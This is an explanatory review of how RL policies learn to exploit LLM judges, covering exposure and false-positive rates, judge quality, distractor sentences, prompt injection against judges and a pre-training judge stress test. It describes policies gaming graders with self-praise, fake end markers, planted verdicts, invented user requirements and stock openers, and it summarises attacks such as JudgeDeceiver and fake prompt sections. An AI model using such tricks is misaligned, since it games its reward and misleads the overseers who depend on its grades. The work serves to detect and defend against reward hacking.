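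The false-positive rate alone was almost as good as exposure at telling the patterns that the policy would exploit from those it would ignore. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a random exploited pattern above a random ignored one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. A list of texts that the judge accepts is therefore useful by itself, and exposure mainly adds the order and timing. Propensity may matter more in ordinary training, where some texts may be thousands of times rarer than others. In these experiments, the highest dose was only about 13 times the lowest.

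All 12 runs with exploitation used hard questions. On easy questions, patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step did not spread. The judges accepted the patterns 14.7% of the time on both sets, so greater leniency on hard questions does not explain the difference. But difficulty may not explain all of it, because the two sets came from somewhat different sources.

In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other. The pattern with the higher exposure spread first in all six runs, within the predicted range but earlier than the formula's central estimate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, of which only 1.2% showed reward hacking, had a large influence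 on later reinforcement learning. Larger amounts of contaminated data also led to earlier hacking in all three small models tested. A trainer can therefore accidentally raise a propensity by fine-tuning on answers from a model that already shows the behaviour.

#### Later takeovers

The first text to spread does not always last. In one two-pattern run, the policy began with a propensity of 2.5% for a lone bracket and 0.7% for an empty reasoning opener. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted the bracket on 69% of problems and the opener on 86%. The bracket spread first, at step 40, but the opener followed at step 50 and had replaced it by step 300.

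This follows from the formula for the average advantage. At first the judge accepted about 21% of all answers, so both patterns did better than average, and the more common one received more rewards. Once most answers in a group consisted of the bracket, the average acceptance rate approached 69%. Only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate, such as the opener, could still gain.

In all six runs in which a second pattern spread later, the judge accepted it more often than the first. But a second pattern can spread only if the policy still produces it. In one run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the outputs, and the first pattern was not replaced. Starting exposure therefore predicts the first exploit but not how the run will end, and blocking the first text by rule may just allow another to spread.

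These experiments cover one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers already knew. The patterns mostly replaced the answer. The detection rules excluded any response with real mathematical work, so they would not have counted a wrong solution followed by a claim of success. For text appended to an answer, the false-positive rate in the formula should be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts when the text follows them. Nobody has yet tested this version of the prediction.

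### What else affects the order

Other researchers had reached a similar formula with simpler graders. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added deliberate grading errors to an arithmetic task and found that the overall error rate poorly predicted the damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy in these experiments followed the starting frequency of the trigger, the text that the grader wrongly rewarded, multiplied by its advantage. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the average advantage was too small.

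An average false-positive rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread over questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64. The checker's false-positive rate was identical in both cases. With GRPO and groups of eight, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when the wrong answers differed and rose by about 66 points when they were the same.

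This happens because all the problems train the same weights. If the checker accepts a wrong answer to one problem but rejects it on all the others, the rejections also make the model less likely to give that answer to the first problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared. A claim of success fits any question, so a judge that accepts one on many questions may be more dangerous than a judge that makes the same number of unrelated errors. But the answers in this experiment were only two digits long, so the result may not hold for whole passages.

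Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave several response features the same reward and measured how long each took to spread. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubrics and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had the chosen feature.

| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following task | Healthcare task |
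|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Did not spread | Step 68 |
| A strict layout | Step 301 | Did not spread |
| Praise of the response itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The researchers suspect that blessings and the strict layout were too rare in the tasks where they failed to spread, which fits the idea of exposure. Self-praise spread late for another reason. The model could write it on request in 95% of trials, but during the first 60 steps, responses with self-praise were less likely to do well on the task, so the reward for good work partly cancelled the bonus. Particular words and blessings appeared about equally often in good and bad responses, and they spread much sooner.

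The strict layout also spread slowly once it had appeared. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When asked for this layout, the model produced it in only 66% of trials, so it probably had to learn to do so reliably. With only six onsets to compare, these explanations are plausible but not firmly established.

### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

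A stronger judge should be harder to fool, but it is less clear whether what matters is the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy. Wang (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, and its preference for "Yes" over "No" determined the reward.

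Wang measured a judge's quality before training by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang measured the depth of hacking by how far the false-positive rate had moved from its starting value towards 100%. On this scale, 0% means no change and 100% means the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy.

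| Judge | AUC | Step at which depth reached 50% | Average depth in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 98% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 19 | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 39 | 83% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 25 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 44 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | About 190 (estimate) | 37% |

The last estimate is rough because three of the four runs with that judge ended before they reached 50%. Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly, and the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%. Over all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

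These figures alone can't rule out the judge's lead over the policy as the cause, because with a single policy a better judge also has a larger lead. Wang therefore compared combinations with different policies. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If the lead determined the speed of hacking, hacking the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long. But the small policy reached a depth of 50% at around step 26, and the larger policy at around step 90, so hacking was about 3.5 times faster where the lead was larger. A second comparison of this kind gave a similar result.

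The evidence on pace is still weak. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not statistically separate the effects of the judge's AUC and the gap on either pace or depth. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did and came from a different model family, so it was not a clean test of a weak judge. Wang also selected a new predictor from eight candidates and tested it blind on three further judges. The new predictor ranked two of the three pairs correctly and AUC ranked all three correctly, but a random ordering of the judges would get all three pairs right one time in six.

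Unlike Wang, Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation, and some of their most accurate judges readily accepted a lone bracket. Both results can hold because the hacks in Wang's runs were themselves ordinary answers. Wang's team of one researcher and AI agents examined 220 accepted answers and found that 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a number. AUC measures how well a judge spots such mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how the judge would treat a planted verdict or an unrelated passage.

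Exposure also helps explain why these policies found no stranger text. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded the small policy, about 76% of the policy's answers were wrong early in training, and the judge initially accepted 26.5% of wrong answers. Plausible mistakes therefore had an exposure of about 20%, or 13 of the 64 responses at each step. Among the patterns that spread first in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the lowest exposure was 0.75%. The comparison is rough because the Qwen judge gave a graded score, not a pass or fail. If ordinary mistakes already earn rewards this often, a policy has little need for a rare passage, at least in runs of 150 to 250 steps.

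### Long passages

A policy is much less likely to sample a long passage than a single bracket, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a passage has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.99, the policy will complete it about 5% of the time once it has begun. At 0.90, the chance of producing that exact passage falls to about 2 in 100 trillion. Many different wordings may work equally well on a judge, so the policy is far more likely to produce some version of a text than any particular one, but it is still much more likely to find text that is predictable.

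Some long passages are habits the policy already has. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model went on to an unrelated problem even before training. In such cases, a trainer can sample responses, count how many contain a second problem, and calculate exposure as for any other text.

A passage with several unusual parts probably has to develop in stages. In another invented example, a policy refuses to answer 2% of the time, follows 1% of its refusals with a false ending, and follows 1% of those endings with praise for itself. The complete passage appears in 2 of every million responses. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses each would contain it 0.15 times on average, so the policy would probably never sample it.

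But if the judge prefers a refusal to a poor answer, refusals can spread by themselves. Once they make up 90% of responses, a refusal with a false ending appears about 2.3 times per step. If the ending raises the score further, it can spread too, and then praise after the ending becomes just as common. Each part makes the next more likely, so an exposure calculated before training would fail to predict the complete passage. If only the complete passage raised the score, the policy could not learn it part by part in this way.

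The grading scale probably affects how easily such stages can follow one another. When a judge only accepts or rejects, a part that doesn't change the verdict adds no reward, so once the judge accepts every refusal, an added ending can't improve the result. Liu and colleagues used a finer reward in their runs with pointwise judges. They multiplied each possible score by the probability that the judge gave it and summed the results. An ending that made a 9 slightly more likely could therefore raise the reward, even if the most likely score stayed the same.

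Their Llama policy's combination of a refusal, invented rules and self-praise could have grown in this way, and the late jump in the policy's scores fits this explanation. So does the "increasingly complex code" that *Gaia2* describes. Neither case proves it, because a jump in the score does not show the order in which the parts appeared. Saved responses from successive checkpoints could settle the question.

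A text's absence before training therefore gives a trainer only limited reassurance. If none of 4,000 sampled responses contains the text, then with 95% confidence the policy produces it in less than 0.075% of responses. In a step with 256 responses, it would be rewarded at most 0.19 times on average, which is too rare for it to become the first exploit in a short run like those of Lyu and colleagues. In a longer run, other text may make the missing passage more likely, so the trainer should sample the policy again at later checkpoints. The trainer should also test whether the beginning of a suspicious passage raises the score without the rest.

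## Comparison with distractor sentences and prompt injection

Two older kinds of misleading text resemble what policies write for their judges. A *distractor sentence* is an irrelevant sentence added to a passage to make a question-answering model give a wrong answer. *Prompt injection* is text inside data that a model takes as an instruction. A model misled by distractors has to get better at identifying relevant text, while a model that follows injections needs a firmer boundary between its instructions and the text it works on. A trainer who finds appended text in a run should therefore work out which kind it resembles before choosing a defence.

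### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. A system could therefore do well by picking a phrase of the right type from the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Jia and Liang built sentences that would expose this shortcut, in four steps:

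1. A program changed the meaning of the question. It replaced nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign television.
2. The program picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. In this case it was "Central Park".
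3. About 50 grammar rules combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other crowdworkers removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer.

This left up to five versions of each sentence. Jia and Liang added each version to the end of the paragraph, one at a time, and scored the system on its worst answer. The average F1 score, which compares the words in the system's answer with those in the correct one, fell from 75% to 36% across the sixteen systems. On four of the systems, they also tried ten-word strings that a computer search had assembled without regard to grammar. These strings repeated words from the question but meant nothing, and they lowered the average F1 of those four systems to 7%.

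The added sentences misled people far less than they misled the systems. Crowdworkers scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 79.5% on the worst-case versions, but the second score counts the worst of five attempts, so it also includes ordinary slips. When one randomly chosen sentence was added to each paragraph, people scored 89.2%, while the sixteen systems averaged about 47%. When one of the four main systems switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

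Readable sentences also transferred between systems better than gibberish did. Gibberish strings tuned to one system cut its score to 7.6% but left the other three at 54% to 61%. Readable sentences chosen against the same system cut its score to 27.3% and the others' scores to between 33% and 40%. The false refusals that Liu and colleagues' policy wrote were also readable, and they worked on a judge that was not used in training. It would be useful to know whether readable appended text generally transfers better, because a reference judge is less likely to catch text that fools more than the training judge.

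### Retraining and the changed attack

Jia and Liang then retrained a system called BiDAF on paragraphs with distractor sentences. This seemed to work until they put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used a different list of fake answers. The retrained system then did almost as badly as the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training.

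In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) repeated the experiment with a stronger system and more varied training sentences. They put each sentence at a random position and drew the fake answer from all answers of the right type in the dataset. The table gives F1 scores from both studies.

| System | Distractors in training | Original attack | Changed attack |
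|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | None | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| BiDAF | Always at the end, fixed fake answers | 70.4 | 39.2 |
| Stronger system | None | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Stronger system | Always at the end, fixed fake answers | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| Stronger system | Random position, varied fake answers | 77.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the training sentences mattered more than the choice of fake answers. The stronger system still scored 73.7 on the changed attack when its training used random positions but the old list of fake answers. When the training sentences always came last, it scored 79.5 with the distractor sentence at the end of the paragraph and 52.0 with it at the start. The varied training lowered scores on ordinary paragraphs by about one point.

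The changed attack still combined an altered question with a fake answer, so the result does not show that varied training protects against other kinds of text. Similarly, if a developer trains a judge on examples of attacks and it then does well on new examples from the same generator, it may only have learned to recognise patterns in that generator's output.

### Irrelevant text and newer models

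Irrelevant text can still mislead language models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on problems from eleven datasets, adding a random document, a random chat or a passage that another model had written to resemble the question. They removed passages that would have helped with the answer.

Average scores fell by 8% to 81%, and passages that resembled the question usually lowered them most. The average for gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments, fell from 72.0 to 61.1 with random documents, 54.9 with random chats and 50.2 with similar passages. However, these are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down. The 81% drop was for an 8-billion-parameter model whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With ordinary averages of the same scores, similar passages lowered that model's average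 by about 45% and gpt-oss-120b's by about 21%.

The models also wrote more reasoning when the passage was more like the question, even though they got more answers wrong. Longer passages did not have this effect, so the models probably used the extra reasoning to check whether the passage was relevant. A prompt designed to help models find the relevant text made little difference. With similar passages, it raised a small Qwen3 model's average score from 24.6 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning on such problems raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4.

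Other studies suggest that reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from distraction. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025), several models' accuracy dropped to almost zero on a test of general knowledge, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the highest accuracy throughout. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resisted better than the 8-billion-parameter version. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, and that these mentions were much more common in wrong answers.

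But some irrelevant text is easy to ignore. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models a four-step logical deduction mixed with up to 128 unrelated rules. Only some models lost accuracy, and only when there were many unrelated rules. This could be because the rules shared no terms with the deduction, or because a four-step deduction is short and easy.

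All of these tests asked models to answer questions. A judge evaluates an answer and is often given the correct one, so its failure rates may be quite different. Many of the tested models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *direct* injection, the person talking to the model writes the instruction, for example to make a customer-service bot ignore its developer's rules. In *indirect* injection, the instruction is in something the model reads while doing a task for someone else, such as a web page, an email or the CV in David C's example. An instruction to the judge inside a response is indirect injection, because the judge receives the response as material to grade.

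Outside authors have good reasons to attack judges, because a high benchmark rank is good publicity and a search engine or an agent may use a judge to choose a result or tool. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues developed JudgeDeceiver, which optimises a text to make the judge choose the attacker's response. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, it succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases, and two common injection detection methods missed at least 70% of the attacks.

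Simpler attacks also work. Al Masoud and colleagues also describe experiments by Maloyan and Namiot in which injections succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attacks on the judge's own prompt succeeded more often than attacks in the submitted text, by 15 percentage points on average. A policy can normally use only the weaker attack, because it writes the response and cannot edit the rest of the judge's prompt.

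#### A constant answer that wins

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text as the answer to every question on a benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compared this text with a real model's answer to each of the 805 prompts. The text answered none of them, so a careful judge should always have preferred the real model's answer.

Texts that praised themselves or asked for a high rating won less than 1% of the time. Another text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It appeared to end the section with the two responses, then supplied a new task and two empty responses, and GPT-4 compared the fake pair instead of the real one. This text won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, and 86.5% once the researchers added an optimised opening. The best verified model at the time scored 57.5%. The fake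 sections contained no argument that the answer was good, so the text won by confusing GPT-4 about which part of the prompt was which.

Self-praise sometimes works, though. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions to math problems, and judges scored them up to 8% higher on average. Larger judges were not much more resistant, and warning the judge in its prompt did not remove the effect. The persuasive language may have worked better here because it came with a solution, whereas the constant answers had nothing to support their claims.

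### The three compared

The table compares the typical forms of each. Real cases of appended text can have features of both older attacks.

| | Distractor sentence | Prompt injection | Appended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | A researcher, usually with a program | An outside author who wants a certain output | The policy |
| What selects it? | The tested system's worst answer, or chance | The author's judgement, or a search guided by the model's outputs | The judge's rewards during training |
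| Does it contain an instruction? | No | Yes, openly or disguised as part of the prompt | Sometimes |
| Must it read naturally? | Yes in the main version, no for the ten-word strings | No, but strange text may be easier to detect | No, but the policy must be reasonably likely to write it |
| What does it displace? | The sentence that holds the answer | The developer's or user's instructions | The answer, the question or the grading rules |
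| Does the right output change? | No | No | No, unless the judge should mark down padding |

The last row gives the reason all three count as attacks or errors. In step 4, crowdworkers checked that the right answer was still correct, which corresponds to checking that appended text does not help answer the question.

### Which attack a case resembles

A second, solved problem is closest to a distractor sentence. It would fool a judge by looking like the work the judge is supposed to check, much as the sentence about NBC looks like an answer to the question about ABC. It contains no instructions and no claim about where the response ends. The run that produced such text did not test a judge that reads the response, but the findings on similarity suggest that, after a train problem, a second train problem would be more misleading than a probability problem. A trainer can test this by replacing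 the second problem with others and grading the response again.

The defence to borrow in this case is to make the judge find the relevant part first, for example by quoting the final answer to the original question before giving a verdict. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark for reward models with an off-topic category, in which a response answers a related but different prompt. This category is a useful source of test cases, although its off-topic material replaces the answer instead of following it.

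A fake end marker is an injection, even if it doesn't tell the judge what to do. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a line announced the end of the policy's response. Like the fake sections in the constant answer, it made text from the response look as if it came from another part of the prompt. The trainer should look to defences that separate instructions from data. Training the judge to ignore irrelevant material is a less obvious remedy, because the praise after the marker would be highly relevant if another grader had really written it. Defences that separate instructions from data can still fail, as the markers and warnings in Liu and colleagues' judge prompts did.

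A made-up user requirement is a prompt injection because the judge applies it as if the user had asked for it. It also resembles a distractor sentence because it keeps the topic and much of the wording of the real request but changes a few details, as step 1 of Jia and Liang's recipe does to a question. A judge that refuses all commands in a response may still accept a plausible false statement about what the user wanted. The judge could guard against both the injection and the similar wording by listing the user's requirements before it sees the response.

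This case also shows that findings about outside attacks may not apply to trained policies. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina and colleagues (2024) found that short phrases that raise the score of almost any text were much more effective when the judge scored one text at a time than when it compared two. This suggests using pairwise judges, but Liu and colleagues' policy did better on hard prompts after training with one, partly because the requirements it invented counted against the other response. A fixed phrase can't easily do this because it has to work on every question.

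A bare claim that the answer is correct resembles neither attack, because it contains no instruction and need not look like the question. Lyu and colleagues found that one small judge accepted a claim that mentioned theorems but showed no working on 90% of problems, and accepted a fake system notice ordering a positive verdict on only 30%. In two runs, the policy initially wrote the notice more often than the claim, but the claim still spread first. The newer Qwen3.6 judge, which readily accepted a lone bracket, accepted the notice on 0.6% of problems. A judge that passes a test for prompt injection may therefore still be easy to exploit.

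### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is the number of attempts. Jia and Liang tried at most five readable sentences per question, whereas Lyu and colleagues graded 76,800 responses in a single run. But many attempts don't guarantee that a policy will learn to exploit the judge. When Lyu and colleagues trained a policy without seeded patterns against a judge that readily accepted several of those patterns, only five of the 76,800 responses contained any of them, and the policy exploited none.

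The policy also keeps changing in response to the judge. Jia and Liang had to move the distractor sentence to the front of the paragraph by hand to discover that the retrained system was still weak. Training would reward a policy that sometimes puts such text in a new place, so the policy would do it more often without anyone planning the change. A defence that stops every example in a fixed test set may therefore fail during training.

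Outside attacks can also adapt. BITE, the attack in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, tries different style changes and learns from the judge's scores which ones work. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* uses judges' scores as the reward for training a model to write preambles meant to raise the scores of another, unchanged model. This is almost the same as ordinary training against a judge, except that the exploitation is deliberate. Adaptive attacks like these are probably a better guide to what a policy could find than any list of known phrases.

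An outside attacker can use text that a policy would practically never produce. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) compares texts by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It reports perplexities of a million or more for strings from some optimisation-based attacks, but only 1 to 100 for the short texts it found by following a judge's own predictions of likely words. A filter for high-perplexity text could catch those strings but would miss most of the short texts.

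Their results also show that a defence against injection can help one judge far more than another. They removed every text that contained special symbols, role markers, verdict words or phrases that introduce an answer. When the remaining texts replaced the whole response, Omni-Judge accepted wrong answers 1.4% of the time, down from 30.4%. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also accepted ordinary words as correct answers. It accepted one everyday word on at least half of the problems in each of four datasets.

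Finally, appended text can arise without an attacker, so restricting who can submit text doesn't help. Training doesn't favour hiding the text unless the reward does, so it can be as blatant as a page of invented rules, which makes it easier for a person to spot. But if a trainer subtracts reward whenever a detector flags a response, training can favour text that the detector misses, which may be harder to recognise.

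## Testing a judge before training

A trainer can find many of a judge's weaknesses before training starts by having it grade wrong answers with suspicious text added to them. This test takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues tested their judges in about 12 hours on one small GPU, while their main training runs took about 175 GPU-hours. The test also gives the false-positive rates needed to calculate exposure.

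### The procedure

1. Sample answers from the starting policy on the training questions, and keep several hundred wrong ones. An answer key or a reference judge can identify them.
2. Copy each wrong answer and add suspicious text to the copy. Do this for every known kind of text, in several wordings.
3. Grade the answers with and without the text, using the same prompt, decoding settings and code as in training.
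4. Count the verdicts that flip from rejection to acceptance.
5. Grade correct answers with and without the text, and check that the judge still accepts them.

Some kinds of text have to fit the question. A second, solved problem can come from elsewhere in the training set, but a person or another language model has to write an invented requirement for each question. Small changes in wording also matter. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the words "The solution" as the answer to school mathematics problems, it accepted them 7.6% of the time, compared with 36.6% for "Solution:".

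The third step needs the most care because changing the prompt or decoding can greatly alter the result. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B accepted stock phrases on 12.8% of school mathematics problems when it gave its verdict immediately, but on 87.6% when it reasoned first and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and questions from mixed subjects, the same change lowered the rate from 51.4% to 5.3%. A test with a shorter prompt or a single verdict may therefore not show how the judge will behave in training.

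The code around the judge can have weaknesses too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends stress-testing reward code before training, and gives the example of a checker that accepts the first number in a response. Lyu and colleagues' script extracted the last box, so the judge received text inside the box but not text after it. Test responses should therefore go through the whole pipeline.

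In an invented example of the fourth step, a judge grades 500 wrong answers and accepts 20 without any added text. With a claim of success at the end of each answer, it accepts 60 of the 480 it had rejected and 15 of the 20 it had accepted. The flip rate, which measures the effect of the claim, is 60 / 480 = 12.5%. The false-positive rate rises from 4% without the claim to 75 / 500 = 15% with it, and the 15% is the measure of exposure.

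If the judge gives ratings, the trainer can record the change in the average rating or in the share of bad responses that reach a cut-off. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues used a cut-off of 4 for a 70-billion-parameter judge that rates responses from 1 to 5. Without added text, 37.7% of bad responses got a 4 or 5. With the most effective string of each length, the share averaged 80.9% across lengths. The strings therefore raised the share by about 43 percentage points, roughly half the effect that the 80.9% figure alone would suggest.

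The fifth step catches judges that reject almost everything. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the smallest that Zhao and colleagues tested in that family, had the family's lowest false-positive rate. But its agreement with human graders was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it would have been useless for training.

### Replacement tests

A *replacement test* uses the suspect text as the whole response, with no answer, to measure whether the judge detects that the answer is missing. An *append test* adds the text after a wrong answer to measure whether the text can make the judge miss the mistake. A judge can pass one test and fail the other.

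Replacement tests suit the kind of collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw in a training run. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

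The researchers then tested judges with ten responses of this kind: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers in four languages. The questions came from five datasets, and every judge had the correct answer in its prompt. The table compares the error rates with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public benchmark of ordinary responses.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one phrase on one dataset |
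|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR (fine-tuned for grading) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

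Qwen2.5-72B and the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the larger model accepted stock phrases about 60 times as often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response.

The errors also depend on the questions. Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of competition mathematics problems but never on the mixed-subject questions. A judge that passes a test on a public dataset may therefore fail on the questions used in training.

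All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, accepted only two of the 14 strings that Lyu and colleagues tried on it, one on 1.5% of problems and the other on 0.4%. But a recent judge isn't necessarily robust, since a lone bracket can fool Qwen3.6.

People thought up these ten phrases, but Li and colleagues took fluent strings of up to seven tokens from judges' own predictions. They tested six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems. In the other two, the most effective string fooled the judge on 69% and 79% of the problems.

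These figures are much higher than ordinary false-positive rates, because a problem counts if any string in the pool works on it. For Llama-3.3-70B on competition mathematics, the most widely effective string worked on 32.7% of problems. The best 70 strings together covered 71.0%, and all 936 covered 99.85%. A policy writes only a few answers to each question, so it can't try hundreds of strings and submit the one that works. The rate for a single string is more useful for estimating exposure, and its median was 30.3%.

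### Append tests

Li and colleagues also ran an append test. For each problem, they took the correct answer to a different problem, put it in a stock sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is [number]", and appended one string. They skipped cases where the borrowed answer was also correct or the string contained the correct answer. Most judges graded 50 problems from each of the four datasets, and Omni-Judge graded 300 from each. Again, a problem counted if any string in the pool worked.

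The replacement column gives averages over the same four datasets.

| Judge | Replacement | Append |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 6.2% | 0% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0% |

Master-RM is a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject stock openers. Without an added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers, so the strings caused nearly all the errors. The judges still accepted at least 96.3% of the correct answers.

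A trainer who had only the replacement results would have ranked the judges badly. Omni-Judge did better than Qwen3-4B on the replacement test, but its error rate on the append test was seven times Qwen3-4B's. Some of the overall fall between the two columns may be because the append test used smaller pools of strings for several judges.

The append test may also have been too easy. An answer from another problem can be obviously wrong, such as a length when the question asks for a probability. A policy's own mistakes are often closer to the right answer, which is why the procedure above starts with those. The added strings were only a few tokens long, so the results are weak evidence of how these judges would grade a wrong answer followed by a second solved problem or a page of invented rules.

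### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Choosing a judge by its accuracy can lead a trainer to the wrong one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to grade mathematics answers, using about 20,000 of the model's own gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that a rule-based checker had failed to accept, the fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%.

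The researchers then trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy with each version of the judge. A rule-based checker graded every answer first, and the judge rechecked the answers that the checker rejected. With the original model as judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grading of the same responses. The policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rule-based checker alone.

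With the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply at around step 450, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long run of random characters. Its best checkpoint scored only 55.6. On a second training set, the fine-tuned judge led to a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule-based checker alone.

Huang and colleagues later tested 16 judges on 471 problems, giving them 13 kinds of text as complete answers, including symbols, random characters, planted verdicts, fake system messages and claims of correctness. As expected, the fine-tuned judge accepted them more often on average than the original model did (18.8% compared with 12.3%). The results are less clear for the two kinds of text that the policy used. The fine-tuned judge accepted random characters less often than the original model (10.6% compared with 20.8%), and the rates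 for symbols were fairly close (29.5% and 23.6%).

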